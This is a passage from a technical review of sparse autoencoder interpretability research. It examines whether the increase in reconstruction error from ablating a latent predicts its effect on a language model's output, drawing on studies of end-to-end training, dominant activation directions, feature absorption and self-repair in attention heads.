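P has 20 times the effect of Q in ordinary use, although the network is five times as sensitive to Q's direction. Dividing the effect by the norm still ranks P first, so the result isn't a pure measure of sensitivity. A researcher who wants to know which latents support the model's normal behaviour should use the raw effect, measured where each latent is active and weighted by how often it fires. Someone choosing a direction for steering has more reason to care about sensitivity, and should also check the network's response at the strength they intend to use.

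The error increase can't help that second researcher, because dividing it by $\Delta^2$ gives exactly 1 for every latent when the decoder direction has length 1 and there is no residual term.

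## Experiments that compare reconstruction with effects on the model

An obvious way to test the proxy is to ablate many latents one at a time, record the error increase and the output effect for each, and correlate the two. No published study seems to have done this. Existing experiments mostly compare whole autoencoders or groups of latents, and the few that study single latents don't measure the error increase.

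### Training on the output instead of the activation

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, just before the attention step of layer 6, each with 46,080 latents. The local kind had the usual loss. For the end-to-end kind, they spliced the reconstruction into the model during training and replaced the squared error with the KL divergence from the model's original output. The downstream kind added a penalty for reconstruction error at every later layer. Neither the end-to-end nor the downstream kind was penalized for reconstruction error at layer 6 itself.

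They picked one autoencoder of each kind with a similar effect on the model's loss:

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents alive | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to keep the increase in the model's loss the same. When Braun and colleagues held the number of active latents equal instead, both new kinds raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the local kind did. Giving the local kind a larger dictionary or twice the training data made no noticeable difference.

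The end-to-end autoencoder reconstructed the activations at every later layer much worse than the local one did. The model may therefore have reached similar predictions through different computations, which would be weak evidence about what it normally uses. The downstream autoencoder is better evidence because its errors at later layers were almost the same as the local one's, even though it reconstructed layer 6 less accurately. Some of that gap may come from reconstructions of the wrong length, but the result suggests that an ordinary autoencoder uses some latents for parts of the activation that the later layers hardly need.

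The locally trained latents also pointed in more similar directions than the end-to-end ones. On average, the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher. This is what we'd expect if local training splits features into fine variants that help with reconstruction and do little for prediction. But the experiment compared whole dictionaries, so it doesn't identify which latents do little for prediction, or show whether the rise in reconstruction error for those latents was large or small.

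End-to-end training took between 2 and 3.5 times as long, and Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't require it. He trained autoencoders on squared error as usual and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The new loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} \right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

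with $\alpha$ recalculated for each batch, so that the two terms always had equal weight. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this short finetune removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss caused by splicing. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20, where training hadn't finished converging.

Karvonen also tried smaller repairs. An adapter that changed the autoencoder's weights by only a rank-2 matrix gave more than half of the benefit, and combining different repairs added little. He concludes that autoencoders trained on squared error share a fault that is easy to correct. If a very small adjustment recovers much of the lost performance, the gap between reconstruction and prediction in the earlier result need not mean that thousands of latents are useless to the model.

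On SAEBench, a set of tests for practical uses of autoencoders, ReLU autoencoders got better at isolating single concepts after finetuning but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. Bal also cites a finding from the same benchmark, based on more than 200 autoencoders, that better scores on measures such as reconstruction don't reliably lead to better practical performance.

Comparisons between designs show similar results. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the normalised reconstruction error and the KL divergence for five designs, each with 64 active latents. The KL figures are on the paper's own scale.

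| Design | Reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

The two measures rank the designs in the same order, except that TopK and RouteSAE are swapped. But the size of the error predicts the size of the effect on the model poorly. From RouteSAE to ScopeSAE, the error rises by about 40% and the KL divergence becomes six times as large.

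Splicing in ScopeSAE also made the model predict the next token better than it did with its original activations. The paper's explanation is that ScopeSAE discards a part of the activation that is irrelevant to prediction, which raises the reconstruction error without doing harm. The high KL divergence counts against this, because removing a part that had no effect on the output would leave the output unchanged. The output evidently does depend on that part, even if the model predicts better without it, so a researcher who wants to explain the model's actual behaviour can't ignore it.

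### Errors of equal length

Gurnee's 2024 experiment, mentioned earlier, held the squared reconstruction error fixed. He replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, so any difference in the output must come from the direction of the change. Averaged over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

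The result looked like a defect in sparse autoencoders, which seemed to make the mistakes that hurt the model most. Lee and Heimersheim replied, first in a forum post signed Daniel (2024) and then in a paper, that the random points were a poor baseline. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random point at a given distance from a real activation is equally likely to lie in any direction, so most of the change is in directions in which activations hardly vary.

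Lee and Heimersheim built two better baselines, both of which move the original activation along the difference between two other activations. The first uses two artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the second uses two real activations. In both, the direction of the move doesn't depend on the original activation. Earlier baselines moved the original towards another activation, which partly erases the original, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this alone increases the effect on the output.

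At layer 6, reconstructions from autoencoders with different numbers of active latents caused nearly the same KL divergence as the artificial differences. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes did more damage than the artificial differences and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim do not explain this variation.

The reply shows that autoencoders have no special defect, but not that reconstruction error is a good measure of the effect on the model's output. Both sides found that changes of equal length can have very different effects, but they disagreed about which changes make a fair comparison.

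Lee and Heimersheim then pushed activations along the decoder directions of single latents that were inactive on the text. Pushes of equal size should increase reconstruction error by about the same amount, so differences in KL divergence reflect how sensitive the network is to each direction. All the types of latent they tested had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random. Some types had more effect than the artificial differences, and others had less.

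The end-to-end latents from Braun and colleagues had the weakest effect when all three kinds had about 30 active latents. This is surprising because end-to-end training is supposed to find the latents that matter most to the output. Daniel suggests that such an autoencoder keeps the KL divergence low partly by placing its errors in directions that activations rarely take. Consistent with this, moving an activation along an end-to-end autoencoder's error had little effect up to a distance of about 50, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations at that layer. Beyond 50, the KL divergence rose steeply.

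Comparing end-to-end and local autoencoders with the same number of active latents may not be fair, because thirty active latents explain more of the model's performance in an end-to-end autoencoder than in a local one. The results are also averages over many latents, so they don't show how much individual latents of the same kind differ.

### Latents that fire and latents that matter

Comparing autoencoders with different numbers of latents is one way to test whether latents that help to describe a model's activations also affect its output. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared seven Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The widest had 64 times as many latents as the narrowest. They chose versions with about the same number of active latents per token and ran them on 200 texts.

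For each width, they counted how many latents fired and how many were causal. A latent counted as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000, and as causal if its attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the output, passed a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that exactly the top 2% of latents in the narrowest autoencoder passed.

| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
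|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Above the attribution threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka interpret this as a limit on how many directions the model uses. They argue that once an autoencoder has covered those directions, additional latents mostly describe variation that has no effect on the model.

The two counts aren't really comparable, though. The first includes every latent that fires, however weakly, while the second includes only latents with a large enough score. Suppose a wider autoencoder replaces one latent with sixteen specialised ones, each of which fires on a sixteenth of the same inputs and has the same effect when it fires. Each one's average score is then a sixteenth of the original's, so all sixteen count as firing but possibly none count as causal, even though their combined effect hasn't changed. Their average error increases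 would shrink in the same way. A fairer comparison would count the latents whose error increase passes a fixed threshold, and that number might also grow only about fourfold.

The result depends on the threshold as well:

| Threshold, relative to the one chosen | Growth in latents above it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.42 times |
| 0.3 | 12.26 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.10 times |
| 10 | 4.43 times |

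At the loosest threshold, the number of causal latents grew faster than the number of firing latents. Sarkar and Deka had set a test in advance that required growth to stay below tenfold for at least four of the five thresholds. It stayed below tenfold for three, and they report the test as failed. They argue that signal and noise can't be separated at loose thresholds. However, an appendix describes another sweep in which growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.7 times even at a quarter of the chosen threshold. That is hard to reconcile with growth of 12.26 times at 0.3.

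Matching the number of active latents also made a large difference. In the standard Gemma Scope releases, which don't hold that number fixed, the causal count rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka treat the variation in active latents as a confound, because wider autoencoders in that series have more latents active at once. That is reasonable, but it means the headline figure holds for one way of choosing the autoencoders.

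The most serious weakness is in the attribution scores. Over 1,000 latents, their rank correlation with exact activation patching was 0.838, and above 0.95 among the top 5%. Their correlation with zero ablation was only 0.36, and with mean ablation it was 0.19, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Sarkar and Deka define a latent's score as the average size of its value times the gradient. This is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the latent to zero, so zero ablation should be one of its easier tests.

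The p-value for the zero-ablation correlation is 0.01, which suggests a sample of only about 50 latents, so the true correlation could be considerably higher or lower. Still, a latent that is causal by this score may not be causal by ablation, which is the intervention that the increase in reconstruction error corresponds to.

Two of their controls suggest that the score depends heavily on how latents fire. When they replaced the trained decoder directions with random ones, 225 latents still passed the threshold, compared with 328 for the trained directions. When they kept the trained directions and replaced the encoder with a random one, nearly every latent became active and 3,040 passed. In a synthetic model with 50 known causal directions, none of their 24 autoencoders recovered any of them, even by a loose standard of similarity. They conclude that the count doesn't identify a set of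 causal directions.

Across 20 autoencoders, they also measured the correlation between how often a latent fires and whether it counts as causal. It was 0.74 for TopK autoencoders and between −0.70 and −0.10 for the three other types, where latents that rarely fire were more likely to be causal. The error increase, averaged over ordinary text, tends to be larger for latents that fire often. If the negative correlations hold up, ranking latents by average error increase could therefore move causal ones down the list in those three types.

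### Activation size and influence

Setting a latent to zero raises reconstruction error by an amount that depends mainly on the latent's value. Testing whether strongly active latents have larger effects on the model is therefore close to testing whether the rise in error indicates causal importance.

*Beyond Input Activations* reports an experiment on question answering. Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered questions about short passages, and the test included only questions that the model normally gets right. The paper ranked the latents at layer 9 in two ways. One ranking used each latent's average activation over the input. The other multiplied the activation by the gradient of the model's answer before averaging, which estimates how much the answer depends on the latent. The paper then zeroed the top latents from each ranking at every token and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

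| Latents zeroed | Top by activation | Top by gradient-based influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| About 51 | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Activation size gives some information about which latents matter to the model. Zeroing the 51 or so most active latents made the model lose nearly half its answers, while zeroing the same number from the bottom of that ranking made it lose less than 2%. But ranking latents by gradient put the important ones much nearer the top. Removing the top ten in that ranking did slightly more damage than removing the top 51 by activation.

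The difference was larger at deeper layers. At layer 20, zeroing the top group by activation left 73.83% of answers intact, and zeroing the top group by influence left 9.06%. At layer 31 the figures were 69.52% and 6.53%.

The 18.06% overlap between the two top groups is better read as weak agreement between the rankings, because chance overlap is probably well below 18%. Each group contains about 51 latents, half of the 103 active on a typical input. The scores average over a whole passage of more than 100 words, on which far more than 103 latents must have fired at some point. If both rankings covered only the same 103 latents, chance overlap would be about 50%, and 18% would mean that strong activation goes with weak influence.

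Another comparison in the same paper explains why the agreement is weak. Each passage came with several questions. When only the question changed, 90% of the top latents by activation stayed the same, compared with 50% of the top latents by influence. The ranking by activation mostly reflects the text the model has read, which is also what an autoencoder has to reconstruct, while the parts of the text that matter for the answer depend on the question.

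When these tests zero more than one latent, they all zero them as a group, so they don't measure the effect of each latent separately. The gradient ranking also has an advantage because it targets the same answer that the test depends on. That makes it the right tool for explaining a particular behaviour, but a latent with little influence on these answers may matter for other outputs.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that zeroing the most active latents had no more effect than zeroing random ones. They studied a 27-million-parameter recurrent network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. They trained sparse autoencoders on that state, zeroed either the 50 latents with the strongest activations or 50 chosen at random, and let the network continue. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

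| Task and measure | 50 most active | 50 random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 | 0.43 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 | 0.94 |

Rodrigues and Kang tested whether the network's simplified training method, which computes gradients only through the last update of the state, was responsible. They trained two networks from scratch on Sudoku, one with the simplified method and one with gradients through the earlier updates too. Ablation did far more damage in the second network, but the choice of latents again made no difference. Accuracy fell by 29.64 points for the most active latents and 29.63 for the random ones.

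They conclude that the network spreads its computation across the state instead of relying on a few latents. The design allows another explanation. Both kinds of ablation pass the state through the autoencoder and are compared with the output of the untouched network, so both results include the error from splicing. If that error causes most of the change in output, the two results will be similar whatever the latents do.

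Two details suggest this. The autoencoders had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents, and if few of them are active at a time, most of a random 50 will already be at zero. Zeroing those changes nothing, so it is odd that ablating the random group did as much harm as ablating the active one. The small improvement on ARC-AGI-2 was almost identical in both cases, so it also looks like a shared side effect. Running the network with the reconstruction spliced in and no latent removed would show how much of each change the ablation caused. Without that control, the result is weak evidence that activation size is uninformative.

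### Tests of single latents

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) changed one autoencoder latent at a time in two-block transformers. Each transformer had learned an artificial language with known rules: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, or a simple fragment of English. The autoencoders took the activations between the two blocks as input.

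Several latents had clear meanings. In the arithmetic model, where operators come before the expressions they apply to, one latent fired exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. If the model used this latent to decide when to stop, forcing it on should make the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues clamped it to its largest observed value, to zero, and to the negative of its largest value. They tested four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced the required number under all three settings.

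They did the same with a latent that fired only on adjectives in the English model, using evenly spaced values across the same range. This barely changed the proportions of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech in the model's sentences, or the share of sentences that were grammatical.

These latents are close to the earlier hypothetical example of a direction that later layers ignore. A perturbation test would have shown a substantial increase in reconstruction error, even though the intervention had no visible effect on behaviour.

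However, finding no visible effect does not show that there was none. Menon and colleagues looked at finished sequences and proportions of words, so they could have missed a small shift in the model's probabilities. Another latent might also encode the same count, in which case changing only one would have little effect. The models are also tiny, with only one block after the autoencoder for the change to affect.

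Some mismatches between scores and ablation effects arise simply from where in the text the latent fires. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares, latent by latent, the effect of an ablation with the effect predicted by a probe that reads only the final token's activation. Among cases where zero ablation had a real effect, the probe predicted zero or negligible change in 37% on GPT-2, about 30% and 29% on two Gemma models, and 4% on Llama-3.1-8B. In almost all of these mismatches, the latent fired only on earlier tokens, and the model carried its influence forward.

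Measuring the error increase only at the final token would miss the same latents. Summing the error over all tokens avoids this, but also includes tokens that don't influence the prediction under study.

Picozzi's comparison of activation size with KL divergence, described earlier, is still the closest result in a language model to the missing correlation between reconstruction error and output effects. It found a strong relationship for 57 latents at one layer. A larger version would need to account for dominant directions in the activation, since Delisle and Tan found that latents chosen for their large ablation effects often just reconstruct one such direction. It would take little extra work for anyone who already ablates latents to measure output effects.

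In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tests whether changes at one layer of a vision model predict changes in its output. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired each sampled latent in one with the latent in another whose direction matched best. Li then ablated the two latents separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the sampled latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer.

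Li also made the same comparison at the layer itself, without running the rest of the model. If latent $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction and its partner $j$ adds $z_j d_j$, the difference between the two edits, relative to the first, is

$$\frac{\sum \lVert z_j d_j - z_i d_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert z_i d_i \rVert_2^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where the sums run over all image patches. Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' values across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. The denominator is the total error increase from zeroing latent $i$ when the residual term is zero.

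Li predicted that a pair would pass if this ratio was at most 0.25, the same limit used at the output. The prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been wrong for at least 12%. A rule based only on the latents' encoder and decoder directions was wrong for up to 3.4%. Li added the layer comparison after seeing the main results, though it also made fewer mistakes than the rule based on directions on a second sample of latents.

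This result gives some support for using squared distance to tell whether two edits do the same thing, but it doesn't show that larger edits have larger effects. Both of Li's measures are ratios, so a pair of latents that strongly affect the output can get the same scores as a pair that barely affect it.

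## Latents that overlap, cancel or stand in for one another

Most of the tests described so far change one latent and hold the others fixed. A latent can then look important only because another latent was cancelling part of its contribution, or look unimportant because a second latent or a later layer compensates for its removal.

### Removing two latents together

Suppose the residual is zero and the decoder directions have length 1. Ablating latents $i$ and $j$ together then raises the reconstruction error by

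$$z_i^2 + z_j^2 + 2 z_i z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first two terms are the increases in reconstruction error from ablating each latent alone. The third depends on the angle between the latents' directions. The table gives the result when both latents have the value 10.

| Cosine of the two directions | Ablating either one | Ablating both | Ablating one and refitting the other |
|---|---|---|---|
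| −0.9 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 380 | 19 |

In the first row, the two latents mostly cancel. Each adds a vector of squared length 100 to the reconstruction, but their sum has a squared length of only 20. Ablating one latent removes the cancellation, so the error rises five times as much as when both are ablated.

Overlap in the same direction has the opposite effect. In the last row, the separate ablations raise the error by 200 in total and the joint ablation raises it by 380, because after each separate ablation the other latent still supplies most of what they share. The gap grows with the number of latents. If ten identical latents each have the value 1, removing one raises the error by 1 and removing all ten raises it by 100.

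In the last column, the remaining latent can change its value to reduce the error. The increase is then $z_i^2\,(1 - (d_i \cdot d_j)^2)$, which measures what only latent $i$ can supply. It is 19 for both overlapping pairs, but the ordinary test gives 100 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

### A dominant direction that every run rebuilds differently

Cancellation on this scale occurs in real language models. Delisle and Tan trace it to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. Early layers write these values, which help attention heads attend to those tokens. Massive activations also produce the dominant direction mentioned earlier, the first principal component (PC1), which accounts for most of the activation variance in the middle layers.

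An autoencoder can reconstruct PC1 in many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $a$ the activation's component along it. One latent that points along $v$ is enough, but so are two latents with the directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their $u$ parts cancel and their $v$ parts add up to $a$. With $a^2 = 20$ and $\cos^2\theta = 0.05$, they are the pair in the first row of the table. Of the 100 that ablating one of them adds to the error, only 5 lies along PC1. The other 95 lies along $u$, where this activation had no component at all.

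Since $u$ and $\theta$ can vary freely, infinitely many pairs give a perfect reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so its loss doesn't favour one pair over another. A sparsity penalty does, because the pair's values add up to 20, whereas a single latent along PC1 needs a value of only about 4.5.

To test whether this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on ten language models, with several random starting points for each. They spliced each autoencoder's reconstruction into the model, zeroed the latents one at a time, and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose. They counted a latent as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run.

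In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the five most affected models, the number without a match ranged from 43.5 to 48. Most of these unmatched latents belonged to a small group, 38 to 106 per model, that point partly along PC1. This pattern disappeared further down the ranking, and across all latents, those with larger effects were slightly more likely to have a match.

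Delisle and Tan tested whether these latents matter because the model needs PC1. They split each top-50 latent's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, and removed the parts separately. Removing only the outside part reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models, and 71% to 107% across nine models. The figures for Qwen-2.5-7B, in nats of extra loss per prediction, show the cancellation.

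| What they removed from the top 50 | Sum of 50 separate ablations | One joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Part along PC1 | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Part outside PC1 | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The totals are almost the same, but removing the latents one at a time hurts the model mainly by breaking the cancellation outside PC1, whereas removing them all together hurts it mainly by taking away PC1.

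Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation in the activations. For the group of Qwen latents aligned with PC1, the squared lengths of the separate contributions outside PC1 added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. With no residual, the error increases outside PC1 from removing each latent separately would also add up to 457 times the increase from removing them together. The ratio was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and just under 1 for random groups of latents.

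Ablating one latent of a cancelling pair raises the reconstruction error and also gives the later layers an activation with a large component that wasn't there before. Cancelling pairs therefore distort output effects too, even though measuring output effects is the usual remedy when the error increase misleads. Keeping the residual doesn't help, because the activation still shifts by the full $z_i d_i$. Mean ablation and two gradient-based measures gave similar results, with at most 17% of the top 50 matched in the five most affected models.

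The damage to the model is real, but it is weak evidence that the latent stands for something the network uses, since different latents would have caused it in another training run. Cancelling latents may also partly explain why Picozzi found that activation size predicts output effects well in a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-410M, since they would score highly on both measures. Delisle and Tan didn't test that model, but smaller and larger Pythia models were among the worst affected.

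PC1 also distorts the measure of variance explained. The autoencoders reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error was in the rest of the activation. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is about 890. Its autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

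### Taking PC1 out of the autoencoder

As a correction, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the PC1 component from every activation, training the autoencoder on what remains, and adding the component back to the reconstruction. They call this a bypass. If the autoencoder is already trained, a researcher can instead drop from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more, which excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents.

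| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 matched, standard | Top 50 matched, PC1-aligned latents dropped | Top 50 matched, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

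The bypass also reduced the error outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models. One likely reason is that it frees latents for other uses. At tokens with massive activations, standard autoencoders for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

After either correction, the top latents have much smaller effects. In GPT-2, the average loss from ablating a top latent fell from 0.097 to 0.013 when Delisle and Tan dropped the aligned latents, so most of the original effect had come from latents that don't recur.

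However, a latent that recurs across runs isn't necessarily useful for controlling the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from each top 50 and tried to use them to switch the model between "is" and "are". Dropping the aligned latents raised the success rate from zero to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen.

The problem is weak where PC1 is less dominant. In both Gemma-2 models, the top latents were more likely to have a match than the average latent. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents had a match without correction. The problem is also weak for autoencoders with a ReLU and the usual sparsity penalty. With these, 95% to 100% of the top 50 had a match in all eight models tested, as expected from the argument about the size of the values.

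Preprocessing can remove much of the distortion in variance explained. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, for example, rescale every activation before encoding it. In these and the public autoencoders of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the reported error. Leaving out the first token of each text works for some models but not others. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%.

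### Splitting and absorption

Ablating one latent at a time can also miss a feature that matters, because an autoencoder may divide it among several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens.

In feature splitting, two or more specific latents replace a general one. For instance, an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Such latents rarely fire together, so the cross term in the two-latent formula is close to zero and their average error increases add up. As with the sixteen specialised latents imagined earlier, ranking latents individually puts the feature too low unless a researcher recognises the group and sums its scores.

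Absorption is harder to notice. It arises when one feature always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent on that word by adding the S direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general S latent off.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

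The sparsity penalty explains why. If both features have size 1, two separate latents need values that add up to 2. A single latent of length 1 along the sum of the features gives the same reconstruction with a value of only 1.41. If the autoencoder learns this combined latent as the specific one, then on an input with both features, ablating the general latent raises the error by 0 instead of 1, and ablating the specific latent raises it by 2.

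The same pattern appears in an autoencoder at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One of its latents fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent specific to "short" fires instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words starting with S. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

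Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, so the model was using the part of the latent that lies along that direction. With a cosine of 0.12, that part makes up only 1.4% of the squared length of the latent's contribution. Ablating the whole latent would increase reconstruction error a lot, but almost all of the increase would come from parts of the latent that this task doesn't use.

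Testing the general S latent on the word "short" would show no increase in error and no effect on the output. Someone who had labelled that latent "starts with S" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter here.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. All these tests used the first-letter task, so they don't show how common absorption is for other kinds of features. Chanin and colleagues probably undercounted absorption even on that task, because they included only cases where one absorbing latent has a much larger effect than any other and the general latents don't fire at all.

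### Compensation by later layers

Ablating a single latent can also understate its importance because the rest of the network can compensate for the loss. The evidence for this comes from ablating components larger than latents, mainly attention layers and attention heads, which move information between tokens.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted token, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large if later layers only build on the ablated one.

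Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more to the predicted token's logit. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't needed to produce the effect.

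In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

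Part of the repair came from rescaling. As in the earlier example with latents A and B, when the activation gets shorter, rescaling enlarges whatever remains, here the other contributions to the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They argue that self-repair rarely changes which components look important, because importance varies so much between components that even a large proportional error leaves most of the ranking intact. Components near a cut-off could still be misclassified.

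The ranking can fail badly when backup components compensate almost fully for the ablated ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2 small, where the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Ablating the three heads that normally copy the name reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

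Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can't always identify a backup, because a perfectly dormant one can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. They scored each ranking by the chance that it places a real backup above another head, which would be 0.50 for guessing. The new method scored 0.94 and single ablation scored 0.60. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups responded specifically to the loss of the main heads.

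### Backups and counterweights

Ablating a component can have a small effect even when nothing compensates for its loss. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one reads its output and subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. That was the first component's net contribution all along, though it looks as if the network has compensated for 70% of the loss.

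Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair works this way. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true, and found one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the effect on the answer. They then varied how much of the true–false signal these neurons carried, from the normal amount ($\lambda = 1$) through none ($\lambda = 0$) to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$). For each later component, they fitted the line

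$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $E$ is the component's contribution to the correct answer. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should give a flat stretch followed by a rise, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should give a straight line with negative $\gamma$.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at two other values fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line.

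The two accounts can both be true. If "own" equals $-\gamma$, a component contributes nothing in the intact network and steadily more as the signal weakens, so it is both dormant and linear.

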